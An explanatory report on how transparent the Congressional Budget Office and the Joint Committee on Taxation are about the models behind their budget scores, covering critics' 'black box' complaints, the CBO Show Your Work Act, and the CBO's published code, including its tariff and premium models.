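# How open official budget scorekeepers are about their models, and whether an AI risk scorer could publish its own

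## What is a budget score, and what would it take to check one?

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a nonpartisan agency of the US Congress that estimates how proposed laws would affect the federal budget. Congress founded it in 1974 to give lawmakers an alternative to figures from the president's Office of Management and Budget. It has about 270 staff, most of them economists or public policy analysts, and publishes about a thousand cost estimates in a typical year, according to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026). A cost estimate, or score, shows how much CBO expects a bill to change federal spending, revenue and the deficit, usually over the next five or ten years. Anyone can read the scores on the agency's website, but only parts of the models behind them are public, and how much an outsider can verify depends on which parts.

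The CBO works for every congressional committee but gives priority to the House and Senate Budget Committees. The law requires it to score nearly every bill that a full committee approves. Congress can use the score to enforce its budget rules, such as each committee's spending allocation under a budget resolution. The score is advisory, and the Budget Committees, which enforce the rules, don't have to use it. Critics and commentators often call the CBO a scorekeeper, although the agency uses that name for the Budget Committees.

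The Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), a committee of both chambers that dates from 1926, handles most tax provisions. Its nonpartisan staff estimate the effects of changes to income, payroll, excise, and estate and gift taxes, and the CBO must use those estimates in its own scores. The CBO makes its own estimates for customs duties, payments from the Federal Reserve, and most fees and fines, according to CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. According to the JCT, its staff measure every tax proposal against the CBO's projection of revenue and work largely from confidential tax returns. Some bills need both offices, such as the 2022 law that subsidized clean energy, for which the JCT staff estimated the tax credits and the CBO estimated the grants.

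### The baseline

A budget score is the difference between two projections, one with the bill and one without it. The CBO's projection without the bill, called the baseline, covers ten years and assumes that current law generally stays in place. Hadley (2018), then the CBO's deputy director, told the House Budget Committee in *The Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* that the baseline is a neutral benchmark rather than a prediction of what will happen.

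Statute sets some of the baseline's assumptions, and some of these differ from current law. CBO must assume that most large programs continue past their expiry dates, and that Social Security pays full benefits even after its trust fund runs out. Together with a similar rule for certain excise taxes, these assumptions accounted for $3.1 trillion of the deficits projected for 2026 to 2035 in the January 2025 baseline, before interest, according to CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing on Oversight* (2026).

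Under such rules, a bill that merely extends an expiring program can score at zero, because the baseline already includes the extension. But current law usually provides no money after the present year for programs that depend on annual appropriations, so a bill that extends one at its existing level is scored as a new cost. Anyone who wants to check a score therefore needs to know the baseline as well as the bill.

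### From bill text to published figure

*How Economists Can Help Inform Economic and Budget Analysis* (Kling and Williams, 2026) describes the steps CBO analysts follow. The analysts read the proposal, decide through which channels it would affect the budget, translate it into inputs for a model, run the model accounting for people's likely reactions, review the result, and write it up.

Analysts often first have to use judgement when they read the bill. A 2019 bill told the Department of Education to study the physical condition of all US public schools but didn't say how. After talking to experts, the analysts assumed that the department would collect existing information and inspect a sample of schools. The CBO's primer on uncertainty (2025) acknowledges that the score would have been higher if they had expected extensive site visits.

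Next, the analysts estimate how many people or firms a proposal would affect. Section 71301 of the 2025 reconciliation act, a large tax and spending law, ends marketplace health insurance subsidies for several groups of immigrants, starting in 2027. To score it, the analysts started with data from the immigration service and the State Department on how many people held each immigration status. They adjusted those counts to match the agency's population projections and to reflect government and court actions up to April 10, 2025. Then they estimated how many of them would meet the other conditions for the subsidy, such as the income limits.

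Not everyone who is eligible for a benefit claims it, so the analysts also needed an enrolment rate. Based on published research, they expected recent immigrants to use federal programs less than similar people born in the United States, and they set the rate accordingly. Nearly every score includes behavioural responses of this sort. The Joint Committee on Taxation gives the example of a higher tax on cigars, which would reduce demand for cigars and might increase demand for cigarettes. A conventional score includes such responses but assumes that the policy does not change the total size of the economy. A "dynamic" score also counts the budgetary effects of that change, and Congress asks for one only occasionally.

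The last ingredient is the cost per case. A 2023 railway safety bill would have reimbursed communities for responding to spills of hazardous materials. The CBO expected about 80 incidents a year at an average of about $230,000 each, or roughly $18 million a year. Both estimates are uncertain, since such spills are rare and the worst could cost several times the average.

Managers at several levels then review the draft. Analysts who disagree about a score usually reach consensus, and when they cannot, the director decides, according to CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing* (2018). The published score gives one dollar figure per year rather than only a range, because budget rules require a single number. CBO aims for the middle of the likely outcomes. Many scores include a "Basis of Estimate" section, which describes the assumptions, methods and data sources and names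 the main uncertainties, generally without quantifying them. CBO sends the document to the bill's sponsor and the relevant committees and posts it online at about the same time. Preliminary estimates for bills still being drafted privately stay confidential.

### What counts as the model

For the purpose of checking a score, a model is everything used to get from the question to the estimate: the data, the steps that prepare them, the equations, the assumptions and the code. The railway calculation would fit in a few cells of a spreadsheet. The CBO's health insurance model is much more complex. It is a microsimulation, a program that represents the decisions of many individual people and employers and adds up the results. The CBO also has a fairly simple model of discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress funds each year. In 2018 the CBO reported that the methods in that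 model underlay roughly 40 percent of its formal cost estimates.

Budget estimates for large bills draw on several models. The House version of the 2025 act would have let builders pay a fee for faster environmental review and shielded those reviews from lawsuits. According to Kling and Williams, CBO analysts first estimated how the provision would change the average time to build a project and the variation in that time. They converted the result into a change in the cost of capital, which they entered into CapTax, the agency's model of how taxes affect investment. They also had to judge, without direct evidence, how many lawsuits would be brought under other environmental statutes instead. Someone with only the CapTax code could see the last stage of this calculation but not the reasoning that produced its input.

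Interactions between a bill's provisions also make its score harder to check. The same House bill changed food assistance for poor households in seven ways. Kling and Williams list a ten-year saving for each, plus $66 billion from effects on the wider economy, and the eight figures add up to $371 billion. The CBO's total was $353 billion, because the provisions overlap in the people they affect, and a household that has lost its benefits under one rule cannot lose them again under another. An outsider who reproduced all eight figures correctly and added them up would therefore exceed the CBO's total by $18 billion.

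### What an outsider can check

Suppose a bill offers a new benefit of $1,000 a year. The scorekeeper finds that 2 million people would be eligible and expects 50 percent of them to claim it, a share called the take-up rate. The cost is 2,000,000 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $1 billion a year.

If the scorekeeper publishes only the total, an outsider can do little more than compare it with other estimates or with spending on similar programs. Assuming 4 million eligible people and 25 percent take-up would produce the same $1 billion, so a critic who thinks the number is too low can't tell which assumption to dispute.

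With documentation, the critic can redo the arithmetic. They can see the assumed 50 percent enrollment rate, point to a comparable program where 70 percent of eligible people enrolled, and calculate that the bill would cost $1.4 billion at that rate. They still can't see where the 2 million figure came from.

The real immigration provision shows how far this kind of check can go. The CBO estimated that it would save about $69.8 billion over ten years, and Representative Andrew Clyde asked how many people that figure represented. The CBO answered that marketplace enrolment would fall by an average of 800,000 person-years annually, and enrolment in a smaller scheme, the Basic Health Program, by 200,000. Dividing the average annual savings by these counts gives about $8,700 per person-year if the money comes from the marketplaces alone, and about $7,000 if it comes from both. A reader can compare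 those amounts with actual subsidies, but still has to take the counts and the enrolment rate behind them on trust.

Code would show how the scorekeeper arrived at the 2 million in the invented case, including which survey the program uses, how it fills in missing incomes, and how it projects older population data forward to the year the benefit starts. A reader may catch a mistake, such as a line that counts households where it should count people. But without the original data, nobody can use the program to reproduce the official number. An outsider who runs it on a different survey and gets 1.7 million cannot be sure whether the gap comes from the survey or from an undocumented adjustment.

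With both the code and the data, the outsider can replicate the estimate by rerunning it and getting the same $1 billion. The outsider can also answer new questions. Changing the take-up rate requires only a pocket calculator, but estimating what happens if Congress raises the income limit by 10 percent requires the records of the people just above the old limit.

### Four things "transparency" can mean

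In its latest annual transparency report, the CBO (2026) counts eleven kinds of activity as transparency, including testimony, data files, charts, and meetings with members of Congress. Four meanings of the word matter most for checking a score, and a scorekeeper can be transparent in one of these senses without the others.

The CBO can explain a method, release code, or make replication possible. In February 2026 it published a paper on how it had estimated the 2025 act's effects on the economy, partly to draw criticism from outside researchers (CBO, 2026). It has also released code for CapTax. Replication usually requires data as well as code. The CBO told Congress that some of the material it has posted allows replication, but that in many instances the data are confidential or proprietary, so outsiders would have to get their own legal access.

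A scorekeeper can also let other people change the assumptions. This kind of openness is the easiest to confuse with replication, because a tool that responds to new inputs looks like the model itself. The CBO offers a workbook in which users enter their own path for growth or interest rates and see the effect on the deficit. Its formulas only approximate what the agency's full set of models would produce, according to Criminal Law Library Blog's *CBO Workbook on How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*. Users can learn from the workbook how sensitive the budget is to interest rates, but they can't use it to verify a published score.

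### Replication and accuracy

Replication shows that a given model and data produce the published number, but not that the number is right. If only 30 percent of eligible people claim the invented benefit, it will cost $600 million, but the code will still return $1 billion every time anyone runs it. Errors can also cancel. A scorekeeper who counts twice as many eligible people as there are and expects half the true take-up rate will get the total exactly right, even though both estimates are wrong.

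The natural way to test a score's accuracy is to compare it with what later happened, which is sometimes possible. Hadley reported that early estimates of the health insurance subsidies in the 2010 Affordable Care Act were nearly right for the first two years, 2014 and 2015, but far above actual spending in 2016. Spending under the 2009 stimulus law ran 9 percent above its score through 2013, mostly because the economy recovered more slowly than the CBO had expected. An outsider who faithfully replicated the CBO's economic forecast would have made the same forecasting error.

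Most budget scores cannot be compared cleanly with actual outcomes. Many bills never become law. When one does, its effect is usually a small part of a large account, so if spending comes in high, nobody can tell whether the baseline or the score was wrong. Access to the model matters more because inspecting the reasoning is the only way to test most scores.

Even when an estimate appears to be far off, it can be hard to tell how wrong it was. In 2022 the CBO estimated that extra money for tax enforcement would bring in $7.1 billion by the end of fiscal year 2024. The Treasury later announced that certain enforcement initiatives had brought in $1.3 billion, and Representative Clyde took this to mean that collections had reached 18 percent of the projection. The CBO replied that nobody could yet say how far the returns had differed from the estimate, because the tax agency had not tracked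 all the revenue tied to the new money. Rerunning the 2022 calculation would not settle the dispute, because it would only produce the $7.1 billion again.

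## What do critics mean when they call the CBO a black box?

Critics who call the CBO a black box mean that Congress can see a bill and the CBO's estimate for it, but votes without knowing how the agency got from one to the other. They use the phrase for four separate complaints: that the agency hides its methods, changes its models without notice, presents its estimates as more certain than they are, and has often been wrong. Publishing the models would address some of these complaints much better than others.

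### From Lee's bill to the 2025 hearing

Critics were making this complaint before the campaign that made it well known. National Review's *Modernizing the CBO* (2014) argued that the scorekeepers' work needed to change "pretty dramatically". A column in The Week called the CBO's work "essentially a black box" but said it was good to have the agency.

Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, introduced a bill to address the complaint in August 2017. The CBO had recently estimated that millions of people would lose health coverage under several Republican plans to replace the Affordable Care Act. In July the House had rejected two amendments that would have halved the agency's funding and eliminated the 89 jobs in its budget analysis division. Each won more than 100 votes, all from Republicans, according to Roll Call's *CBO Would Disclose Research Models, Data Under Lee Measure* (2017).

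Lee made a milder proposal, which was to keep the CBO as scorekeeper but make it publish its data, models and calculations. In *Make CBO Show Their Work*, Lee (2017) called the model "a secret formula even Congress can't be allowed to see". He wanted the CBO to meet the American Economic Association's standard for academic authors, who must make their data available to any researcher who wants to replicate a result.

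The argument revived in June 2025, when the CBO estimated that the House version of the reconciliation act would add $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Joshua Rauh, Benjamin Jaros and Daniel Heil of the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, responded with a series of essays that began with Liberty Lens' *Checking the Scorekeepers*. Rauh and Jaros then wrote in the Wall Street Journal that official scores come from "black-box models updated without documentation and applied inconsistently across legislation", in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Some Links* (2025) reprinted.

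Phillip Swagel, the CBO's director, answered such criticism before the House Budget Committee on 18 November 2025 and called transparency a "fundamental goal". Much of the hearing was about accuracy, however. Representative Ron Estes, a Kansas Republican, introduced transparency as the day's theme and then turned to inaccurate forecasts (Office of Rep. Ron Estes, *ICYMI*, 2025). The committee's chair, Jodey Arrington, won Swagel's support for an independent audit.

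Both parties also cited the CBO's numbers at the hearing. The House Budget Committee's *Top Moments* (2025) reports that Arrington had Swagel confirm an estimate that the 2025 act would lower insurance premiums. Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat, cited other CBO findings to argue that Republican policies would raise families' costs, according to the House Budget Committee Democrats' *At Budget Hearing, Boyle Slams Republican Affordability and Health Care Crisis* (2025).

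In written questions afterwards, Representative Lloyd Smucker pointed out that the Yale Budget Lab, a research group, had built an open-source tax model from the code the CBO released for CapTax. He asked why the agency did not release the code for all its work. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) gives confidential data and a shortage of staff time as the reasons.

### Would publication have prevented the errors?

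As evidence, Lee cites forecasts that missed. In March 2010 the CBO expected 21 million people to get insurance through the Affordable Care Act's exchanges by 2016, and Lee put the real number at 10 million. The National Taxpayers Union's *The CBO Show Your Work Act Would Enhance Transparency in Scorekeeping*, which also backs the bill, gives 12.7 million, which would make the miss smaller. The CBO also expected Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, to grow by 17 million people, but by Lee's count it grew by more than 34 million.

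Lee described both forecasts as off by around 100 percent, but one was too high and the other too low. His Medicaid figures also may not be comparable, because the forecast implies a starting enrollment of about 35 million people, while the later count implies about 40 million.

Two years later, in *Make CBO Show Their Work*, Lee (2019) wrote that the CBO had predicted 8.4 million new jobs by 2012 and a fall in unemployment from 9 percent to 6 percent under the 2009 stimulus law. The economy added 2.6 million jobs, and unemployment fell only to 7.8 percent. Lee wrote that nobody knew what had gone wrong because the CBO had never shown its models.

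Published code would have let readers separate the CBO's economic forecast from its estimate of the law's effect, but running it in 2009 would not have told anyone how slow the recovery would be. Philip Joyce, a University of Maryland professor who has written a book about the CBO, made a similar point in remarks that The Washington Stand quoted. He wrote that turning points such as recessions are especially hard to forecast, and that in 2001 the CBO wrongly projected years of budget surpluses.

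Critics' favourite recent example is the energy tax credits in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act. Estes contrasted an official estimate of $391 billion for the law's energy and climate provisions with $800 billion from Credit Suisse and $1.2 trillion from Goldman Sachs. All three figures are forecasts, so the comparison doesn't show how close the official estimate came to actual spending. The credits had no cap, so their cost depended on how many people and firms claimed them, and Rauh and his colleagues acknowledge that later agency decisions widened their scope. A model published in 2022 could not have included those decisions, but it would have shown how many claims the staff expected, and outsiders could have disputed that number straight away.

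The individual mandate, the Affordable Care Act's tax penalty for going without insurance, makes a better case for publication. The CBO expected the penalty to push many people into coverage, but fewer enrolled than it had projected. The National Taxpayers Union complains that the agency still kept its assumption in 2017, which made repealing the mandate appear to cause a drastic rise in the number of uninsured. The columnist Megan McArdle defends the CBO's secrecy, but agrees in Bloomberg View's *A Transparent CBO Would Be a Pointless CBO* that the agency had overestimated the mandate's effect for most of a decade, and adds that policy writers had only recently noticed.

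If the CBO had published the assumed effect of the penalty, outsiders could have compared it with enrolment data every year. Lee questioned the same assumption in 2017, when he asked why 7 million people would give up free Medicaid coverage just because a penalty was gone. The proposal was still pending, so an answer could have changed votes. Publication is most useful for errors like this, where a doubtful assumption stays in a model after evidence against it has emerged.

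Some Republicans also see a partisan pattern in the mistakes. Rauh and his colleagues write that errors seem to favour Democratic priorities, making tax cuts look too expensive and new spending too cheap. The health insurance subsidies don't fit this pattern, since the CBO's early estimates for 2016 were far above actual spending. The claim that the staff are politically biased rests on some employees' donations to Democrats and left-leaning groups over 25 years. Joyce rejects it too, saying in an article that Econbrowser (2025) excerpted that the Washington Post's fact-checker had debunked it.

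### Hidden methods

The best evidence of hidden methods concerns the Joint Committee on Taxation. When a tax rate rises, people report less income, partly because they avoid the tax legally and partly because they evade it. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage change in reported income for each 1 percent change in the share of an extra dollar that taxpayers keep. The committee's staff use a table of elasticities by income bracket. They cite studies with estimates from 0.1 to 1.0, but they don't publish the values they chose or supply them on request, according to Liberty Lens' *(Un)Conventional Tax Scoring*.

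To see how much this matters, suppose a group of taxpayers has $1 trillion of income, all taxed at 37 percent, and Congress raises the rate to 40 percent. The taxpayers now keep 60 cents of each dollar instead of 63, about 4.8 percent less. If nobody reacts, the increase raises $30 billion. With an elasticity of 0.1, reported income falls by about 0.5 percent and the increase raises $28 billion. With an elasticity of 1.0, reported income falls by 4.8 percent and the increase raises only $11 billion. The committee's staff exclude changes in hours worked from this step, so they would probably consider a narrower range, but an outsider can't tell how much narrower.

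The JCT staff also estimate some responses, such as how many people will claim a new credit, outside their main tax model and add a dollar adjustment afterwards. For a dynamic score, they run three models of the whole economy and blend the results, with weights that vary by bill. They don't publish the method for setting the weights, so outsiders can't work out the blended figure in advance.

The charge is weaker against the CBO itself. Some of its assumptions are visible enough for opponents on the left to attack. The American Prospect criticized it for assuming that federal investments earn half the return of private ones. The agency also posted new code in early 2026, which Rauh and his colleagues called "real, tangible progress" in Liberty Lens' *A Good Start*. They still could not trace an estimate from the published material to a final score, and they wrote that the JCT "remains a black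 box".

### Silent changes and false precision

Rauh and Jaros's main example of a silent change is the 2025 reconciliation act. They say the CBO scored it with interest-rate assumptions and methods that the agency was still revising, presented the result as definitive, and probably made the bill look worse for the budget than it was.

Any scorekeeper has to stop updating at some point if it wants to compare one draft of a bill with the next. The CBO's April 10 cut-off for counting government and court actions served this purpose. But a revision that then appears soon after the vote can look like concealment. A dated list of changes would let readers judge whether it was.

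The CBO does explain some changes. In February 2024 it said it had lowered its projection of revenue from tax enforcement, partly because the tax agency was slow to hire and train auditors. From 2018 to 2020, outside experts advised the CBO on a new version of its health insurance model, and it named them in CBO's *Technical Review Panel*. These examples don't resolve the complaint about interest rates, but they are evidence against the broader claim that the agency changes its models in secret.

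The CBO and its critics agree about the facts behind the charge of false precision. The agency has published ranges for some economic and deficit projections, with a two-thirds chance of containing the outcome, but it generally gives none for individual bills. It says that calculating them would delay its work and that it often lacks the necessary data.

Rauh and his colleagues accept that budget rules require a single dollar figure. In Liberty Lens, they object to the same precision where no rule requires it, such as in estimates of the uninsured, which the CBO typically rounds to the nearest 100,000. Smucker suggested the "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence labels that intelligence agencies use, which the CBO could adopt without publishing any code. Open models would also let outsiders vary several assumptions at once and see how much the result changed.

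### What the Show Your Work Act would require

Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the current version of Lee's proposal, H.R. 724, in January 2025. The first clause of the *CBO Show Your Work Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require the CBO to post every "fiscal model, policy model, and data preparation routine" that it uses to estimate the effects of legislation. The clause has no size threshold, so it would cover a small spreadsheet for railway spills as well as the health insurance simulation.

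A second clause extends the duty to any update of a model or routine. This would make otherwise unannounced changes public, but the CBO would not have to explain them. Rauh and his colleagues want it to explain each one.

The third clause, the most demanding, would require the CBO to publish, for each cost estimate, the data, programs, models, assumptions and other details of the calculation "in a manner sufficient to permit replication by individuals not employed by" the agency. An outsider would need the exact version of the model and the inputs behind that particular score, so posting a general model would not be enough. Even Rauh and his colleagues suggest starting with regular reports and large bills to keep the cost down.

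The fourth clause deals with data that the CBO must not disclose. In place of the data, the agency would publish:

- a complete list of the variables
- averages, standard deviations, numbers of observations and correlations, as far as the secrecy rules allow
- a reference to the statute that forbids disclosure
- details of how to contact whoever has unrestricted access to the data

An outsider could use these statistics to build an artificial test file and check that the program runs. But the program might not produce the official number from that file, because an average and a standard deviation don't show, for instance, how many people earn slightly more than an income limit.

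The bill also has no rule for models that could reveal secret data if published. Its exception for secret data applies to the third clause but not to the first, which requires the CBO to publish every model. The CBO says it cannot release some models because users could work back from them to the secret inputs.

All of this would take effect six months after enactment, and the bill provides no money for the work. The bill also leaves out the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), so the elasticities and model weights that critics have documented most carefully would stay hidden even if Congress passed it. Rauh and his colleagues therefore want to extend the bill to the JCT.

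### Who wants it, and who does not

Support in Congress has been entirely Republican. ProPublica's *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2017) lists 22 cosponsors for the first Senate bill, and its pages for the 2019 and 2021 versions list 20 and 14. Davidson's 2025 bill began with 32 cosponsors in the House. None of these bills has become law. As of June 2026, PolicySoup's *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2025) showed H.R. 724 still with the House Budget Committee, with no activity. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in early January 2027. Republicans controlled both chambers when Lee first introduced the bill and again in 2025 and 2026, so Democratic opposition can't fully explain why it hasn't passed.

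The coalition is broader outside Congress. The signers of the R Street Institute's *An Open Letter to the United States Senate* (2017) included Heritage Action and FreedomWorks on the right, the progressive group Demand Progress, and several associations of journalists. They wanted the CBO to be well funded and thought showing its methods would put its work "beyond reproach". The National Taxpayers Union supports the 2025 bill but also praises the CBO for explaining more of its methods and moving its summary of uncertainty to the front page of cost estimates.

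Defenders of the agency reply that it already explains its work. Keith Hall, its director in 2017, told an audience at Boston College that the staff documented their models as well as they could, presented them in public and wrote working papers about them. He said that when they analysed a bill, they asked the committee which research and data it wanted them to consider.

McArdle accepts that the models are an "inscrutable black box" and thinks this is useful. In her view, the CBO can restrain Congress because politicians treat its score as the only number that counts. If think tanks could run their own versions of the model, politicians would pick whichever result they liked. She concedes that open models might be better and faster.

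Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, makes a different objection in *Oversight of the Congressional Budget Office* (2018). He told the House Budget Committee that scoring is at its core "a judgment exercise", although many people imagine that analysts simply run a model for each bill. How fast a program spends its money depends on factors such as how well an agency can carry out the law, which analysts judge from experience. He therefore called the demand for replication "misplaced" and urged Congress to ask for a better "Basis of Estimate" section in each score.

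This describes many small bills well. The cost of the 2019 bill on school buildings depended mainly on how analysts expected the Education Department to do the survey, and no code would have settled that. It describes the health insurance simulation less well, because that program combines thousands of individual decisions that no written summary could reproduce. An analyst's judgement also usually ends up as a number, such as the 80 railway spills a year in the estimate for the 2023 safety bill. The third clause of H.R. 724 would require the CBO to publish that number, but not the reasons for choosing it.

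## What has the CBO published, and can an outsider follow it to a score?

The CBO already publishes some of what the Show Your Work Act would require. By April 2026 it had posted code for more than a dozen models, and outsiders can rerun several of them and get the agency's results. They still can't follow a large bill all the way to its score, because the calculation uses models that the CBO has described but not released in full.

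### From one program to 25 repositories

In 2018, the CBO released the code for its model of potential output, the most the economy can produce on a sustained basis. The agency uses this model in its ten-year economic forecasts. The House and Senate Budget Committees were holding a series of hearings on the agency at the time. In Government Executive's *CBO Boosts Transparency In the Face of Lawmaker Wrath*, Keith Hall, then the director, called the release "unprecedented" but denied that the push for transparency was a direct response to lawmakers' complaints. Hall also issued a report that August on the agency's efforts to explain its work. The CBO now sends Congress a transparency report every year.

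In May 2020 the CBO opened a page on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code in project folders called repositories. The heads of the CBO's divisions decide what to post. The agency's manual encourages them to release code, data and documentation "to the extent practicable" (Perese, 2023, *CBO's Use of GitHub*). Before a release, the research director has the code reviewed to check that it reproduces the results and reveals nothing sensitive. This guidance sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to release a model.

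For five years the page grew slowly. It had four repositories in December 2023 and six in the summer of 2025, when Rauh and his colleagues began their essays. At the November 2025 hearing, Swagel cited the work of scoring the reconciliation act and promised more models in 2026. The agency then posted ten models between 17 and 24 February, and by April the page had 25 repositories, according to the CBO's latest transparency report. In May the agency added a slide deck explaining its tariff model. A passage from its October newsletter, reprinted in Criminal Law Library Blog's *Articles Posted in Congressional Budget Office*, still directed readers to GitHub for models and code but gave no newer count.

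The CBO took longer to publish its detailed figures for appropriation bills, which provide more than $1 trillion a year. In *CBO Has Made Important Progress in Transparency, but Additional Steps Are Needed*, Dickerson (2021), a former budget director at the conservative Heritage Foundation, praised the agency for releasing more data and interactive models. But he complained that it still sent its account-by-account analysis of these bills to only a few dozen congressional staff. Without that analysis, most members could not see when a bill made room for more spending by reusing a cut that existed only on paper and had been claimed in previous years.

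Hall told Congress in 2017 that the CBO was developing a plan to publish this analysis. In January 2026 the CBO said that, starting with the 2026 bills, it would post the reports soon after each bill became law. The public will therefore see the details only after the vote, although congressional staff can ask for them earlier.

### What the 2026 releases contain

The ten new models cover very different parts of the agency's work:

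| Model | What the CBO uses it to estimate |
|---|---|
| Conventional Tariff Analysis Model | Effects of tariffs on the budget |
| Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Payment Increase Model | Cost of temporarily paying doctors more under Medicare |
| SPR Sales Model | Budget effects of selling oil from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve |
| Sanctions Penalty Model | Future revenue from civil settlements |
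| Social Security Trust Funds Model | Balances of the retirement and disability trust funds |
| Permitting Model | Effects of permit rules on private investment |
| Discount Factors Model | Factors for converting future payments into present values |
| State Unemployment Rate Model | State unemployment rates and eligibility for extended benefits |
| Markov-Switching Macrosimulation Model | Uncertainty in forecasts of unemployment, inflation and interest rates |
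| Maintenance Delay Model | Maintenance delays on conventionally powered Navy ships |

The Medicare payment model is probably the closest to a score, because the CBO built it to estimate the cost of one kind of provision. The models for tariffs, oil sales, settlements and Social Security also estimate amounts that appear in the budget. Most of the rest supply inputs to other calculations.

Outsiders could already run CapTax, which the CBO used for the last stage of its estimate for the House version of the 2025 reconciliation act. With the permitting model's code, they can also examine how the agency estimates the effect of permit rules on investment. They still have to take the analysts' assumption about lawsuits on trust.

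The CBO also updated four older repositories in February 2026: a model of business investment, a model of private insurance premiums, CapTax, and the code for checking the accuracy of past projections. Users need such updates because they can't reproduce this year's baseline with last year's parameters.

Another four repositories hold code that prepares Medicare and Medicaid data, such as a routine that builds one summary record for each person on Medicaid. The Show Your Work Act would also cover this kind of code. Readers can inspect how analysts clean and combine the records, but they usually can't run the code on the same data because privacy law protects it.

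A usable release needs more than code. The CapTax repository includes files of model parameters and a list of the exact version of every software package the model needs. The CBO instructs users to recreate that set-up on their own computers before running anything. Otherwise, a newer version of one package could change the result, and the user might mistake the difference for an error in the model.

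### Inside the tariff model

The tariff model estimates how a change in tariff rates would affect imports from each country and the revenue the government collects on them. CBO's (2026) slide deck uses the example of a higher tariff on Brazilian coffee. Some buyers switch to coffee from Mexico or Colombia. Coffee as a whole still costs more, so some switch to imported tea or soda. Imported drinks as a group also cost more, so some switch to American ones. The model calculates these three shifts in turn, using narrow customs categories for the first and broad industries for the other two.

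How far buyers switch depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 5, a 1 percent rise in the price of Brazilian coffee relative to Colombian coffee lowers purchases of Brazilian relative to Colombian coffee by about 5 percent. For the shift between countries, the model uses this formula:

x = h × [P ÷ ((1 + t) × p)]^σ

Here x is the country's new imports of the product, measured against the product's original total. The country's original share is h, its price before tariffs is p, the tariff rate is t, and σ is the elasticity. P is an average price across all the countries that sell the product, which the model calculates as follows, with Σ meaning the sum over those countries:

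P = [Σ h × ((1 + t) × p)^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

If a tariff makes Brazilian coffee more expensive than the average, the fraction in the first formula falls below 1 and imports from Brazil shrink. A larger σ makes them shrink more. The formulas for the other two shifts have a similar form but smaller elasticities, because buyers switch more easily between two countries' coffee than between coffee and tea, or between imported and American drinks.

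The long-run elasticity between countries averages 5, a figure the CBO took from a 2014 research review by the economists Keith Head and Thierry Mayer. The elasticity between products is two-thirds as large, and the elasticity between imports and domestic goods is half as large. In the first year, the elasticity between countries is only 1.4, and the other two are proportionally lower, because firms need time to find new suppliers.

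Suppose the United States imports $100 million of coffee from Brazil, $150 million of coffee from elsewhere and $250 million of other drinks. It puts a 10 percent tariff on the Brazilian coffee, which used to enter duty-free, and foreign sellers don't change their prices. If nobody reacted, the tariff would raise $10 million a year. With the average first-year elasticities, imports of Brazilian coffee fall to about $89 million and the tariff raises $8.9 million. With the long-run elasticities, imports of Brazilian coffee fall to about $67 million, other coffee imports rise to about $161 million, and the tariff raises $6.7 million.

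The CBO runs the model once for each of the 11 years in its projection, each time with higher elasticities, meaning that buyers switch more readily. The elasticities also vary across 108 industries. In the long run, half of the industries have an elasticity between 3.5 and 5.3, but the figure is 1.7 for tobacco products and 13.3 for petroleum and coal products. Because the CBO publishes these figures, anyone who thinks buyers would switch faster can identify the number they dispute, whereas critics can only guess at the JCT's elasticities of taxable income. The CBO warns that there is little evidence on the long-term effects because the United States has not changed tariffs by this much in many decades.

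Most of the inputs come from public sources. The analysts use monthly import data from the Census Bureau, calculate existing tariff rates by dividing duties by imports, and project future imports with growth rates from the CBO's economic forecast. The user has to supply a new tariff rate for every product from every country.

Setting those rates takes judgement, so two people running identical code could get different revenue estimates if they read the same tariff order differently. Some tariffs apply only to the value of the steel or copper inside a product. Goods that qualify under the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada may enter duty-free. The agreement with the European Union caps the total rate on some goods, so the analysts have to know the old rate before they can calculate the new one.

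After running the model, the CBO adjusts the results for tariffs that start partway through a year, goods already at sea that often escape a new tariff, and importers who may pay up to 45 days after their goods clear customs. It also subtracts an amount for lower income and payroll taxes, because firms that pay tariffs have less left for taxable profits and wages. For its baseline and dynamic estimates, the agency enters the tariff results into other models of the economy.

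The CBO describes the code on GitHub as "a version" of the model and doesn't explain in the deck how it differs from the one its analysts use. Outsiders can use the method to test different elasticities or compare two tariff plans. In November 2025 the CBO estimated that the tariff increases since January would reduce deficits by $3 trillion through 2035. To reproduce that figure, an outsider would also need the analysts' full table of tariff rates, the size of each later adjustment, and any results used from other models.

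### Results that outsiders can reproduce

In its January 2026 answers to Congress, the CBO gave three examples of results that users can reproduce: its central estimates for three illustrative policies in a 2019 report on financial regulation, its projections of private insurance premiums, and its evaluations of its own accuracy. In 2023, Perese said all four CBO repositories then on GitHub came with instructions for replication. They included CapTax and a program that corrects a household survey for people who don't report their benefits.

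None of these is a cost estimate for a bill. The financial regulation model comes closest, but the policies in that report were examples rather than legislation. The CBO uses the numbers from CapTax and the premium model in other estimates.

Anyone can replicate the premium model's result, but that result can still depend heavily on judgement. The model projects private insurers' spending per insured person, which the CBO uses as the basis for premiums. Its main equation is a regression, a formula fitted to past data, using 25 annual observations from 1999 to 2023. The equation predicts each year's spending growth in excess of medical inflation from the previous year's growth and the growth of after-tax income over six years. The analysts then add forecast medical inflation.

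The CBO's analysts also adjust the model's result by hand. Topiwala and Hopkins (2026), in *Premium Growth Model Annual Report*, report that the CBO added 2 percentage points to projected premium growth for 2024 and 1.5 points for each of 2025 and 2026. It did so because data from the federal employees' health program and interviews with insurers, actuaries and employers suggested that costs would keep rising quickly, partly because of expensive cancer and weight-loss drugs. The CBO now projects premium growth of 7.1 percent for 2026, up from 5.5 percent in the previous edition, which had no adjustment for that year. The analysts' judgement therefore probably accounts for much of the increase, although forecasts of income and medical prices also changed. An outsider can subtract the 1.5 points to get the equation's own projection, but can't rerun the interviews to check whether 1.5 was reasonable.

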